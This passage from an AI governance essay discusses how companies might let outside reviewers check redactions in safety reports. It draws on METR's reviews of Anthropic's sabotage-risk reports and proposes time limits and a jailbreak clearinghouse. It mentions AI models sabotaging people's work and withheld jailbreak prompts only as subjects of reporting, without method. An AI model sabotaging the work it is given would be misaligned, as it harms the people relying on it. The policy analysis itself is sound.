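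An outside reviewer who sees the full report could make decisions about what to redact more credible. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of a report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, and METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. In a review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the full text and considered both how much Anthropic had redacted and whether its public reasons for the redactions were convincing. Google, Meta and OpenAI have since joined Anthropic in giving METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

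These reviews show that a company can let outsiders check its redactions without publishing the hazardous details. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the reviews covered general risk reports. A company trying to hide an embarrassing incident would have little reason to invite a reviewer, so a custodian would need the power to appoint one.

Companies could also be required to explain what they leave out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends this because readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the company's assessment. It adds that a regulator with the necessary legal authority should generally receive important safety information even if it is confidential.

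Time limits would require whoever wants to keep a detail secret to justify doing so. The Forum's example of 12 months does this only weakly, because it allows wider sharing after that period but does not require it. A custodian could instead release a withheld detail on a set date unless an outside reviewer agreed that it was still dangerous. The reviewer might extend the restriction on a working prompt several times, especially if it still worked on open models.

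Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want their proposed clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would give attackers little help. In the invented case, the developer could reasonably ask the custodian to withhold the exact conversations for another year, but could not use the same argument to hide the three weeks in which it ignored the researcher's email.
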